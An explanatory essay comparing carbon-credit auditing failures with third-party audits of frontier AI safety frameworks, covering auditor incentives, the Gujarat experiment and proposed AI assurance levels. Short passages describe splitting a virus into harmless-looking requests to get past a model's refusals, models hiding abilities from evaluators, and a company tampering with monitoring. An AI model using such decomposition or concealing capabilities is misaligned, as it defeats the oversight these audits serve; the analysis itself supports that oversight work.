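In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) concluded that local pressures missing from the data were unlikely to account fully for the excess credits. Another defence of the projects is that such pressures made their forests more vulnerable than the controls, and the researchers tested how strong the pressures would have to be to explain the excess.

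*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, April 2026) is the most useful summary. It combined six evaluations covering 44 projects and found that developers had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. The gap came from projects' unrepresentative comparison areas and the way they modelled deforestation, not from the choice of satellite data. West and Guizar-Coutiño co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent assessment, but it does pool several methods.

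Swinfield's team also found that four in five projects had protected some forest. According to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, nine projects that issued many credits accounted for much of the excess. A typical project may therefore resemble the 40,000-credit example above, in which the developer did real conservation work but claimed several times more credits than that work justified.

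### The same problem without trees

Probst and colleagues examined whether other kinds of project did better. They gathered 14 studies, covering 2,346 projects, that compared the projects with a credible alternative, such as similar land outside the scheme or the same factory before it could earn credits. The projects had earned 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued under the main programmes. The team estimated that about 812 million of these credits represented no real reduction in emissions.

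| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction found | Developers would probably have built the wind farms anyway |
| Improved forest management in the United States | No significant reduction found | Owners earned credits for forests they already logged lightly |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overestimated how much fuel the new stoves saved |
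| Destruction of SF6, an industrial greenhouse gas | 16% | Factories made more waste gas in order to destroy it |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Baselines assumed too much deforestation |
| Destruction of HFC-23, another industrial greenhouse gas | 68% | As with SF6, but to a lesser extent |

The American forest projects show how a baseline can be accurate on average and still fail. The rules often set the baseline at the region's average carbon per hectare for that type of forest. Owners whose land already held more than the average could join, change nothing and collect credits for the difference. Owners with less had little reason to apply. Economists call this adverse selection, and an auditor would not have detected it even by measuring every tree correctly.

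The Russian factories that destroyed SF6 had a more direct way to earn credits. Their output of the waste gas jumped when producing more of it could earn them more credits, and it exceeded standard international values by up to 85 times. A measurement at the plant would have confirmed their claim, because they really did destroy the gas.

Cookstoves are easier to test because researchers can decide by lottery who gets one. In one such trial in India, 96 of 187 households received an efficient stove. Their firewood use did not differ significantly from that of the other households, and 40 per cent of them also kept using their old stove.

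The overall figure mixes voluntary credits with credits from government and United Nations programmes, and some rows of the table rest on very few projects. Probst and colleagues counted statistically insignificant reductions as zero, so they may have missed small real ones. But they may also have overstated reductions by leaving out several known problems, such as forests that burn down after the developer has sold the credits.

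### Taking the baseline away from the developer

Verra's answer for forest projects is VM0048, a methodology it released in November 2023. Verra wrote in its *Response to new West et al. study in Science Magazine* (2023) that it had been working on a new methodology since 2020, so VM0048 was not purely a reaction to the 2023 scandal.

Under the old rules, each developer calculated its own baseline. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) explains that under VM0048, Verra hires outside data providers to calculate baselines for a whole country or state at once. The providers estimate how much forest the jurisdiction will lose, map where the loss is most likely using features such as roads, rivers and towns, and assign each project its share of the estimated loss.

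Suppose the providers expect a state to lose 10,000 hectares a year and find that a project's forest accounts for 2 per cent of the risk. The project's baseline is then 200 hectares a year, regardless of what its developer would have preferred. Because every project's share comes out of the same 10,000 hectares, the projects together cannot claim to have saved more forest than the state was expected to lose. The baseline also expires after six years instead of ten.

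Calyx Global applied the new maps to 15 established Brazilian projects and estimated that they would earn about 40 per cent fewer credits on average. Almost half could lose 50 per cent or more, some could lose 90 per cent, and a few would gain. These estimates were preliminary, and as of mid-April 2026 Verra had not yet issued any credits under the methodology.

Progress has been slow. Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines* reported in 2025 that none of the 13 originally planned maps was final. By April 2026 six were, and Verra then added Colombia, Cambodia and a Congolese province, according to Verra's *REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead*. All 97 existing projects of this type must eventually switch to the new maps. But a project that requests its next verification within six months of a map's release can use its old baseline one more time, and several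 have hurried to do so. Calyx Global expected only three of the five projects in Peru seeking verification in April to use the new map, and none of the four in Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia.

A 40 per cent cut may also be too small. In the worked example it would reduce 40,000 credits to 24,000, which is still four times the real benefit. The comparison is rough, since Calyx Global's 15 projects may have been less inflated than those Swinfield's team studied. But the method has known gaps. The forecast uses a ten-year average, so it will be too high wherever deforestation is already falling. Developers also still choose the figure for carbon per hectare and measure their own forest loss.

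Swinfield and colleagues consider the move to outside data providers critical but insufficient. They want certifiers to wait and compare each project with similar unprotected forest over the same period, much as the researchers did. This baseline could still be wrong, but it would account for an unforeseen fall in crop prices or new government policy. The developer would not know how many credits it could sell until the comparison was done.

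### Three promises from AI safety frameworks

A carbon methodology at least produces a number that someone can later show is wrong. Safety frameworks mix promises that can be checked in this way with promises that no one could ever show a company had broken. Three examples from Anthropic and OpenAI illustrate this.

Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months is procedural, and an auditor can check it almost entirely from publication dates. If seven months pass without a report, Anthropic has broken the promise, unless it has rewritten the promise in the meantime. The auditor would also want a list of what a report must contain, because otherwise a two-page summary could meet the deadline. Keeping the promise doesn't show whether the models are safe.

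A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. A company could test for this by recruiting novices, giving half of them access to the model, and setting everyone a harmless task that calls for similar skills.

Suppose 10 out of 100 novices succeed without the model and 18 out of 100 succeed with it. The model appears to raise the success rate by eight percentage points, but with groups of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to +17.5 points. The result is consistent with the model giving no help and with it nearly tripling a novice's chances. The company could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant help, even though it hadn't ruled out a large effect.

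An auditor cannot settle that argument by checking the data. Someone has to decide before the trial how much help is meaningful, how certain the answer must be, and what happens if the result is unclear. The result also depends on who counts as a novice, how much time participants get, and whether the company switched off the model's safeguards for the test.

The action tied to the threshold is easier to check. If OpenAI's own records rated a model "High" and the company released it before putting any safeguards in place, it broke its promise. The auditor needs the test results, the date of the decision and the date of release, though these don't show whether the company set the threshold at the right level.

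OpenAI's framework also requires those safeguards to be adequate, but it is hard to say what would breach that requirement. If criminals got round the safeguards, OpenAI could answer that adequate does not mean perfect, and a lack of successful attacks might only mean that nobody had tried. Where the company itself judges what is adequate, it is promising only not to release a model until it is satisfied, so an auditor could confirm only that the company was satisfied.

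*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review assesses whether a company followed its framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risk. The paper lists the difficulty of measuring compliance among the practical obstacles to compliance reviews. One option it describes is to translate the framework into a set of controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can check are in place.

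For the promise of adequate safeguards, two controls might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

- Before release, an outside team spends 300 hours trying to get dangerous biological instructions out of the model, and the company fixes every method that works more than once in 100 attempts.
- The company's monitoring system flags at least 95 per cent of a set of harmful test conversations that only the auditor has seen.

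An auditor could find that a company had failed either of these. Whether 95 per cent is enough would still be a matter of judgement, but people outside the company could debate a specific figure instead of vague wording.

Companies have legitimate reasons for avoiding such figures. A target may become obsolete within months, and engineers who know what the test contains may prepare the model only for the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria against such gaming and letting auditors define their own measures, rather than only confirm the ones a company has picked. Publishing the pass mark while the auditor keeps the test questions secret would prevent much of the gaming.

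Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about an evaluation rarely includes enough detail on its exact conditions, whether its conclusions hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. A statement that a model "passed" its biology tests is hard to check if nobody outside the company knows what the tests were. They propose, in part, that auditors judge a company's practices against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. An auditor could then criticise a safeguard even where the company's own promise was too vague to break.

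It also matters who writes the controls. Forest project developers followed detailed rules and still produced bad baselines, partly because the rules left them choices that affected their income. An AI company that turns its own vague promise into precise controls could choose controls it already passes. The equivalent of VM0048 would have an outside body write the controls, or at least set the definitions and pass marks, for all AI developers.

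### Which AI claims need a counterfactual

Many AI promises concern only what a company did, such as whether it ran a test before release, published a report on time, limited access to its model weights or held back a model that failed. Unlike carbon credits, these promises can be checked without a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened otherwise. Homewood and colleagues mention that Anthropic holds an outside certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard, which can also be checked this way.

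Claims about the effect of a model or safeguard need a comparison. "Meaningful help" means more help than a novice could get without the model. A company that says its filters prevent misuse is comparing its product with the same product without filters.

Here AI auditors have an advantage over carbon auditors. A developer can run one copy of a model with safeguards and another without, and put the same questions to both, whereas nobody can observe the same forest both protected and unprotected. Researchers can also randomly assign people to work with or without a model, as they did with the stoves in India. Such trials measure performance on a test, but they can't establish whether releasing a model made a real attack more likely, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had kept it back.

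The comparison also needs a baseline, and developers have a stake in where it is set. A forest developer earns more credits if the forest would otherwise have been badly damaged. Similarly, an AI developer's model looks less dangerous if people could already get dangerous help elsewhere. Homewood and colleagues note that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released.

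Comparing a new model with those already available makes some sense, because withholding it may protect nobody if a rival's model already gives the same help, but this comparison can let risk build up over successive releases. Suppose 10 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous task without AI, and every developer promises to raise the success rate by no more than five percentage points over the best model available. Four companies then release models in turn, each adding four points. An auditor would correctly find that all four had kept their promise, although the success rate had risen from 10 to 26 per cent. If the companies had measured against novices working without AI, the second release would have broken the limit.

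## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A precise claim helps outsiders only if the auditor who checks it reports the findings. In most carbon programmes, the project developer chooses the auditor and pays its fee, which is known as auditee-pays. This was still the norm in July 2026, according to a working group convened by the Integrity Council (ICVCM, *Continuous Improvement Work Program report*, 2026). Frontier AI developers have similar control over outside evaluators, deciding which ones to let in and whether they may return.

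### How the client's money affects the findings

Audit firms face pressure to lower their standards before an audit begins, because a developer can collect quotes from several firms and ask other developers which firms raise the fewest objections. A firm known for leniency therefore wins more work, and a firm that skips the expensive parts of an audit can charge less.

Auditors want repeat business, and a carbon project needs a new verification each time its developer claims more credits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Offsetting Accountability* (2025) notes that the firm that approved a project's design can also verify its results later. To report a bad baseline, that firm might have to admit its own mistake. Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told the climate news outlet Drilled that an auditor cannot tell a developer that 80 per cent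 of its credits are undeserved, because nobody would hire that auditor again.

Call V the future profit that an auditor would lose by rejecting an inflated claim. Call q the chance that someone catches it approving one, and S the loss it would then suffer. An auditor that cares only about money approves the claim when

V > q × S

Suppose V is $200,000, and S is $5 million because the standard-setter would suspend the firm. If q is 2 per cent, the expected loss is $100,000, so the auditor approves the claim. It would reject the claim if q rose above 4 per cent, or if V fell below $100,000. (These figures are invented.)

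Even an auditor that wants to be honest may favour its client without noticing. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, Giles describes an experiment in which researchers asked auditors to imagine representing the seller in a made-up deal. The auditors leaned towards the seller's view even though nothing was at stake. In another experiment, researchers made financial auditors explain their reasoning to a panel, hoping this would make them think twice, but it made the bias worse. The inequality leaves this bias out, and heavier penalties may do little about a bias that the auditor cannot see.

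### Ninety-five overstated projects

Giles and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to know whether a few bad auditors were behind the carbon market's failures. In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025), an editorial in *Science*, they argued that the market is wrong to rely on auditors to guarantee its credits. They presented their evidence in a longer paper published at the same time.

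They examined 95 Verra projects in forest protection, rice growing and cookstoves. They told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy that they chose only projects that Verra or peer-reviewed research had already identified as seriously overclaiming. The projects had gone through 305 audits, about three each. Of the 33 auditors on Verra's list, 21 had audited at least one of these projects. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) puts this at 64 per cent of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024. Four different auditors signed off on the Kariba forest project, which received up to 30 times the credits it deserved.

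So the failures involved far more than one or two careless firms. But the sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often auditors fail. The figure of 21 out of 33 may also overstate the problem. Suppose a fairly careful firm wrongly approves 2 per cent of the claims it audits. After 200 audits, the chance that it has approved at least one bad claim is 98 per cent. Large firms would therefore appear on the list even if they did good work, and a few large firms can carry out most of the audits. ICVCM cites a recent reporting period in which ten firms carried out about 99 per cent of verifications under the Clean Development Mechanism, an older United Nations carbon scheme. To judge any auditor fairly, we would need to know its failures as a share of all its audits.

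The sample also has no comparison group of auditors paid under a different system. It is consistent with developers' money having influenced the auditors, but it cannot establish that.

### What Verra and the auditors replied

Verra responded within five days in *Beyond the Headlines*. It objected that the 95 projects made up less than 4 per cent of those it had validated, and that just four auditors had carried out most of the validations with known problems. It also blamed other causes. The cookstove projects belonged to C-Quest Capital, which had disclosed alleged fraud by its former chief executive, and the forest projects had used methodologies that Verra was replacing. Some auditors of the rice projects had performed badly, but Verra had suspended four of them, which it offered as proof that its oversight works. It pointed out that companies also pay for their own financial audits and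 food safety inspections, and asked, "Who else would?"

Verra's count of four auditors doesn't contradict the count of 21, since many firms could have approved at least one bad project while a few approved most of them. Verra's figure needs the same correction for size, because the four firms might account for most of the bad validations only because they do most of the validations.

The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, which represents the auditors, also rejected the study, as Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025) reported on 1 August. The association accused Giles and Coglianese of selective sampling. It added that auditors only check whether a project follows the methodology and the registry's rules, and that the programme operator is responsible for issuing credits.

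The two researchers answered both replies on LinkedIn, and REDD-Monitor reprinted their answers in *Caveat emptor*. They wrote that they had said from the start that the sample was not representative. They had picked known failures to see whether the same few auditors kept appearing. They noted that Verra had not disputed the conflict of interest, and that the association had acknowledged "subjective bias" in auditors' work but called the practical difficulties of fixing it "unresolved". Verra's new methodologies might improve the credits, but developers would still choose and pay the auditors. Verra also earns a fee on each credit, which gives it a reason not to push auditors too hard.

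The auditors' association is right that an honest auditor who follows a bad methodology will approve bad credits, as the forest baselines showed. Some of these 95 failures would therefore probably have happened whoever paid the auditor. But that limit on auditing contradicts Verra's claim to buyers, quoted by Giles and Coglianese, that auditors ensure a project's climate impacts are real.

Payment matters more when the auditor has more to decide. Bias can affect the result when the auditor has to judge whether an assumption is reasonable, but not when the rules fix the number. Giles told Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit.

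### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment distorts findings comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India, where a court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the regulator a report.

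The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet the plants, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements they reported.

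The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
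- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in both groups. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor, central payment |
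|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the re-check | about 56% | about 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Under the old system, suspiciously many of the auditors' readings had also fallen just below the limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73 per cent of their readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the re-checks.

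Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so better auditors volunteering for the new system doesn't explain the result.

The plants under the new rules then cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Water pollution fell, but air pollution did not change significantly. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

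The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained over the limit. The worst polluters had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator was far more likely to threaten them with severe penalties. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases when plants were less than 50 per cent over the limit.

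The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

Gujarat's pollution auditors became more truthful because their own pay and prospects changed, and a voluntary scheme could change these too. But the plants cut pollution because the regulator could shut them down, and a frontier developer that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no similar penalty. The re-checks also worked because a second team could measure the same chimney a few days later, which is impossible for a forest baseline.

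### Which carbon reforms change the incentive

Accreditation means that an outside body confirms an auditor's competence and procedures. It can keep out unqualified firms, but it does not reduce V, the future business that even certified auditors, such as those in Gujarat, stand to lose. When Drilled asked the United Nations body that supervises the Paris Agreement's new carbon market about auditors' conflicts of interest, the body pointed to its accreditation process and regular surveillance. In its standards, the body asks auditors to analyse threats to their own impartiality but does not address the fact that developers hire and pay them.

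Rotation lowers V, because an auditor that must give up a client next year loses less by offending it. But the auditor still benefits if other developers hear that it is lenient, which may be why Gujarat's three-year limit achieved so little. In carbon markets, the ICVCM report recommends clearer rules on repeat engagements, fees and prohibited relationships. It also suggests that programmes publish the number of working days an audit should take, so that developers can't save money by buying too little of an auditor's time.

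Performance reviews raise q, the chance of getting caught. Since 2024, Verra has graded auditors with a scorecard and can suspend those that do not improve. If q and S are high enough, approving a false claim is riskier for an auditor than rejecting it. Tentative evidence for this comes from Gujarat, where auditors whose work had recently been re-checked became more accurate at plants that still chose and paid them. Giles therefore went too far when she told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy that no amount of oversight will help. Her reason was that an auditor that rejected most of a project's credits would probably go out of business. Her other objection, that the standard-setter's own fees discourage strict reviews, is harder to answer.

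Only assigning auditors and paying them centrally removes most of V. Mongabay reports that in 2024 the carbon rating firm Renoster proposed that Verra draw auditors at random from a pool, pay them from a global fund and reward them for finding overclaimed credits. Transparency International U.S. has also called for independent assignment. The reward is the weakest part of Renoster's plan, because an auditor who earns more by finding faults has a reason to invent them. Gujarat's bonus avoided this by paying auditors more when their findings matched the re-check.

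Verra decided against assigning auditors to projects at random, and explained why in *Building on Strengths, Addressing Challenges*. Accreditation rules require an auditor to check that it has the time and staff before it accepts a job, so Verra might have to offer a project to several firms before one agreed. If the chosen firm had nobody in the region, the audit could cost twice as much as one by a local firm.

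Gujarat avoided most of these drawbacks because all its plants were near two cities and needed similar tests. By contrast, ICVCM counted only about 80 auditors across 14 carbon programmes and found particular shortages of local staff in some regions. But Verra could ask auditors in advance which countries and project types they can handle, then draw only from those that qualify. A smaller pool would make the draw less random, but the developer still wouldn't choose the auditor.

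Isometric, a smaller registry, already selects and pays the auditors itself, and charges the buyers of credits instead. Its chief commercial officer told Drilled that this aligns it with people who want a real effect on the climate. Some buyers do want that, but those who mainly want cheap credits also gain from inflated claims. Giles therefore sees Isometric's approach more as an admission from inside the industry that the conflict exists than as a solution.

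The rest of the market is moving slowly. The Integrity Council's working group recorded that some participants thought a new payment model could help if it came with strong safeguards, but the group did not formally recommend any.

### How AI evaluators get paid, and what else they need

Organisations that test frontier AI models are funded partly by donations and partly by payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed the field in January 2026. Most of the private ones are small non-profits. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. These organisations usually work under individually negotiated contracts, which often restrict what they may publish.

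Even a non-profit that takes no money from developers can face the carbon auditor's problem, because it still needs the developer's permission to test the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could lose them this access. In the inequality, V is then the value of future access, which can be large even when the fee is zero.

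Developers can punish an evaluator for a harsh report even if they don't fund it, because they control access to their models. Suppose a foundation pays an evaluator's entire budget, and the evaluator works with five developers. If it publishes a harsh report and two of them stop cooperating, it can no longer study their models before release. The foundation may wonder what it is paying for, and the evaluator's best researchers may leave for another evaluator that still has access.

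Losing one client can also hurt an AI evaluator more than it would hurt a carbon auditor, because there are so few frontier developers. In other fields, a common warning sign is one client providing more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. A firm that audited only six frontier developers and earned the same from each would get nearly 17 per cent of its fees from each one, and it would need at least ten such clients to bring that share down to 10 per cent. Brundage's team acknowledges that the usual limits may be hard to apply in AI.

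Having someone other than the developer pay evaluators would solve only part of the problem. The developer would also have to give up the power to exclude an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, for instance by promising access for a fixed number of years. That promise alone would not determine how much the evaluator could see.

### Proposed remedies for AI

The easiest remedy is disclosure. AEF-1, an early standard for evaluations of frontier AI, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Brundage and colleagues also suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Readers can then be more suspicious of a favourable report from an evaluator that depends on the developer. But disclosure doesn't remove the dependence, and it may not help much if every qualified evaluator is dependent in the same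 way.

Cooling-off periods address individual loyalties by making people wait before moving between a developer and a firm that audits it. An auditor who hopes to join a developer has a reason to be lenient with it, and one who has just left may be judging a friend's work. But a long wait would make auditors harder to find in AI, because perhaps only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations. As a compromise, Brundage et al. would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs within a larger audit led by someone else. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit.

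A pooled levy would come closest to the Gujarat system. Every developer would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the auditors and pay them. Cost shouldn't be an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that the kind of audit they want for the leading companies would cost $1 million or more. Six such audits at $1 million each, plus 20% for re-checks, would cost $7.2 million. If the six companies had combined revenue of $50 billion (an invented figure), the levy would be less than two cents per $100 of revenue.

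Keeping developers in the scheme would be harder. The levy would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could leave. An industry body that ran the fund might also choose lenient auditors for everyone.

AI tests are easier to re-check than forest baselines, because a second team could repeat a sample of the first team's tests on a saved copy of the same model. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because evaluators specialise. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so there may be only one or two suitable evaluators for a given job. An auditor also needs time to learn how a company works. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. An AI developer could then have the same evaluator for three years without being able to dismiss it.

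Insurers could also pay for audits. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks loses money, so it wants an accurate audit, and the nuclear industry's insurer already uses INPO's findings to assess risk. But an insurer has a financial stake only in the losses it covers. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, a $20 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $500 million one. Some insurers may not want to cover AI risks at all, and Brundage et al. urge governments to rule quickly on insurers' pending requests to exclude them.

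Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these payment models, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They cite the Gujarat experiment as one of the few exceptions. They call for urgent research and for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

Some of the people behind these proposals could benefit from them. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate AI models, and of UL Solutions, a product-testing company. Two others work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain if insurers took a larger role. The paper lists these affiliations and adds that its co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim or speak for their employers. Their interests are still a reason to be a little sceptical of their calls for more auditing. There is less reason to be sceptical of the proposed limits on share ownership,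 consulting work and job moves, because these would restrict the auditors.

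## What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor whom the company cannot dismiss may still miss a breach if the company decides what the auditor sees. The chance that the auditor notices a breach, which is the first of the three chances that make up p, depends on what the auditor can see.

A carbon auditor reads the project documents, visits the site and checks a sample of the data. Even a small random sample can reveal a problem. Suppose a developer has handed out 10,000 cookstoves and a tenth of the households never use theirs. If the auditor visits 30 homes at random, the chance of finding every stove in use is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. That calculation no longer applies if the developer picks the homes. Nor can a visit establish the baseline, which is what would have happened without the project.

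Most of the events that matter to an AI auditor left records, but those records are on the company's own computers. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. They could send questions to a model and read its answers, but they could not see its inner workings or the company's files.

### Four ways to be right about the wrong thing

An auditor who sees only part of a company can describe that part correctly and still mislead people about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds.

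Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. An auditor might find that a company's public chatbot is well protected while its engineers use a more capable model with fewer safeguards and permission to edit the company's code.

Configuration drift is a mismatch between the system the auditor tested and the one people use. A model's behaviour depends on the software around it, such as filters, standing instructions and tools. If an auditor tests a model that cannot browse the web, and a week later the company gives it a browser and loosens a filter, the audit no longer describes the product, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

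A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, which the paper calls non-compositional safety. A model may refuse to write a computer virus but still write every piece of one for a program that splits the job into twenty harmless-looking requests. Conversely, strong controls may keep the risk from a dangerous model low.

The fourth error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may guard its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring but leave the servers that store its model weights less protected. A thief who copies the weights can then run the model without the safeguards the auditor examined. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

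To avoid these errors, Brundage's team wants auditors to judge the company as a whole, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. A carbon auditor who ignores leakage makes a similar error, but can inspect the neighbouring forest without the project developer's help, while an AI auditor may not know that a second model exists.

### Four levels of assurance

Few auditors will see everything, so readers need to know how much confidence a finding deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In the table, an API is the channel outside software uses to send questions to a model, and a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The last column gives the team's estimates from January 2026.

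| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through an API, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents; signed statements from the company | Runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, tries briefly to break the safeguards, interviews key staff | Already, with early pilots complete |
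| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; safety cases; records of decisions and past incidents | Repeats some of the company's tests, looks for abilities the model may be hiding, checks that the audited model is the one in use, interviews staff across departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
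| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full inner workings of all models; training data; detailed computing records; any process, decision or relevant employee | Monitors models and computing use automatically, reviews major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027, if large investments begin soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus logs that reveal tampering and short-notice inspections of buildings and staff | Uses several independent teams, tests hardware for tampering, pays whistleblowers who report hidden computing | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

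Only AAL-4 can rule out significant deliberate deception. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, but it can catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, which exposes carelessness and cherry-picked results. It still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it and that the evidence it sampled is representative of the rest.

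An AAL-3 auditor would catch most concealment. A company could still fool the auditor by tampering with the monitoring system, so someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can would not rely on the result when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 takes its standard from arms control, where each side has to consider that the other may cheat. The paper suggests that the United States and China might need AAL-4 audits to check an agreement on AI safety. Even these audits could miss an entirely new method of evasion.

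Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that audits at the two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company must pay.

The labels could mislead. Financial auditors have long struggled with what they call an expectations gap. The public believes an audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less. A developer that advertises a "moderate assurance" audit may benefit from the same misunderstanding unless the audit report states what the auditor accepted without checking.

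### One promise at four levels

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for hacking ability before its staff start using it. Over one year, the staff use four models:

- The company tested model A a week before staff began using it.
- It tested model B three days late.
- Model C is a retrained version of A. Engineers never listed it as a new model, so nobody tested it.
- Managers hid model D, also untested, by tampering with the monitoring system so that its computing appears as customer traffic.

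The AAL-1 auditor gets access to model A, a copy of the test results and a signed statement that the tests came before internal use. It could accurately write, "We tested model A for three weeks, and the company's documents indicate that it ran its own tests before internal use." But a reader who concluded that the company had kept its promise would be wrong about three of the four models.

At AAL-2 the company supplies a list of its models, A and B, with logs showing when staff first used each one. The auditor compares those dates with the test records and finds that B was tested late, so it can report one breach among the listed models. If the company had listed ten models and the auditor had checked three at random, it would have had only a 30 per cent chance of picking B. Model C is not on the list. An engineer might mention it in an interview, but the auditor cannot count on that.

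An AAL-3 auditor follows all training and deployment, so it would see that engineers retrained A and deployed the result. If the monitoring records are genuine, it could report that the company tested B late and never tested C. The company might answer that C wasn't new, but a precise definition of "new" in the original promise would have prevented that argument.

Only the AAL-4 auditor, which checks the hardware independently of the company's records, could be expected to find model D. It could report that the company kept its promise for one of four models, even allowing for attempts to cheat. Since Brundage and colleagues considered such an audit infeasible in January 2026, outsiders would probably learn about D today only if an employee told them.

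### Designing a compliance review

The levels describe how much an auditor can conclude. A company that wants outsiders to check whether it follows its own safety framework must also settle practical questions. Homewood and colleagues list six, each with three possible answers, from least to most demanding.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
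| What can they see? | Structural information | Structural and procedural information, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical information |
| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short set of specific controls | Against a full set of specific controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key stakeholders | A summary, with private details for key stakeholders |
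| What happens after a failure? | No delay to any action | Certain actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| When does it happen? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

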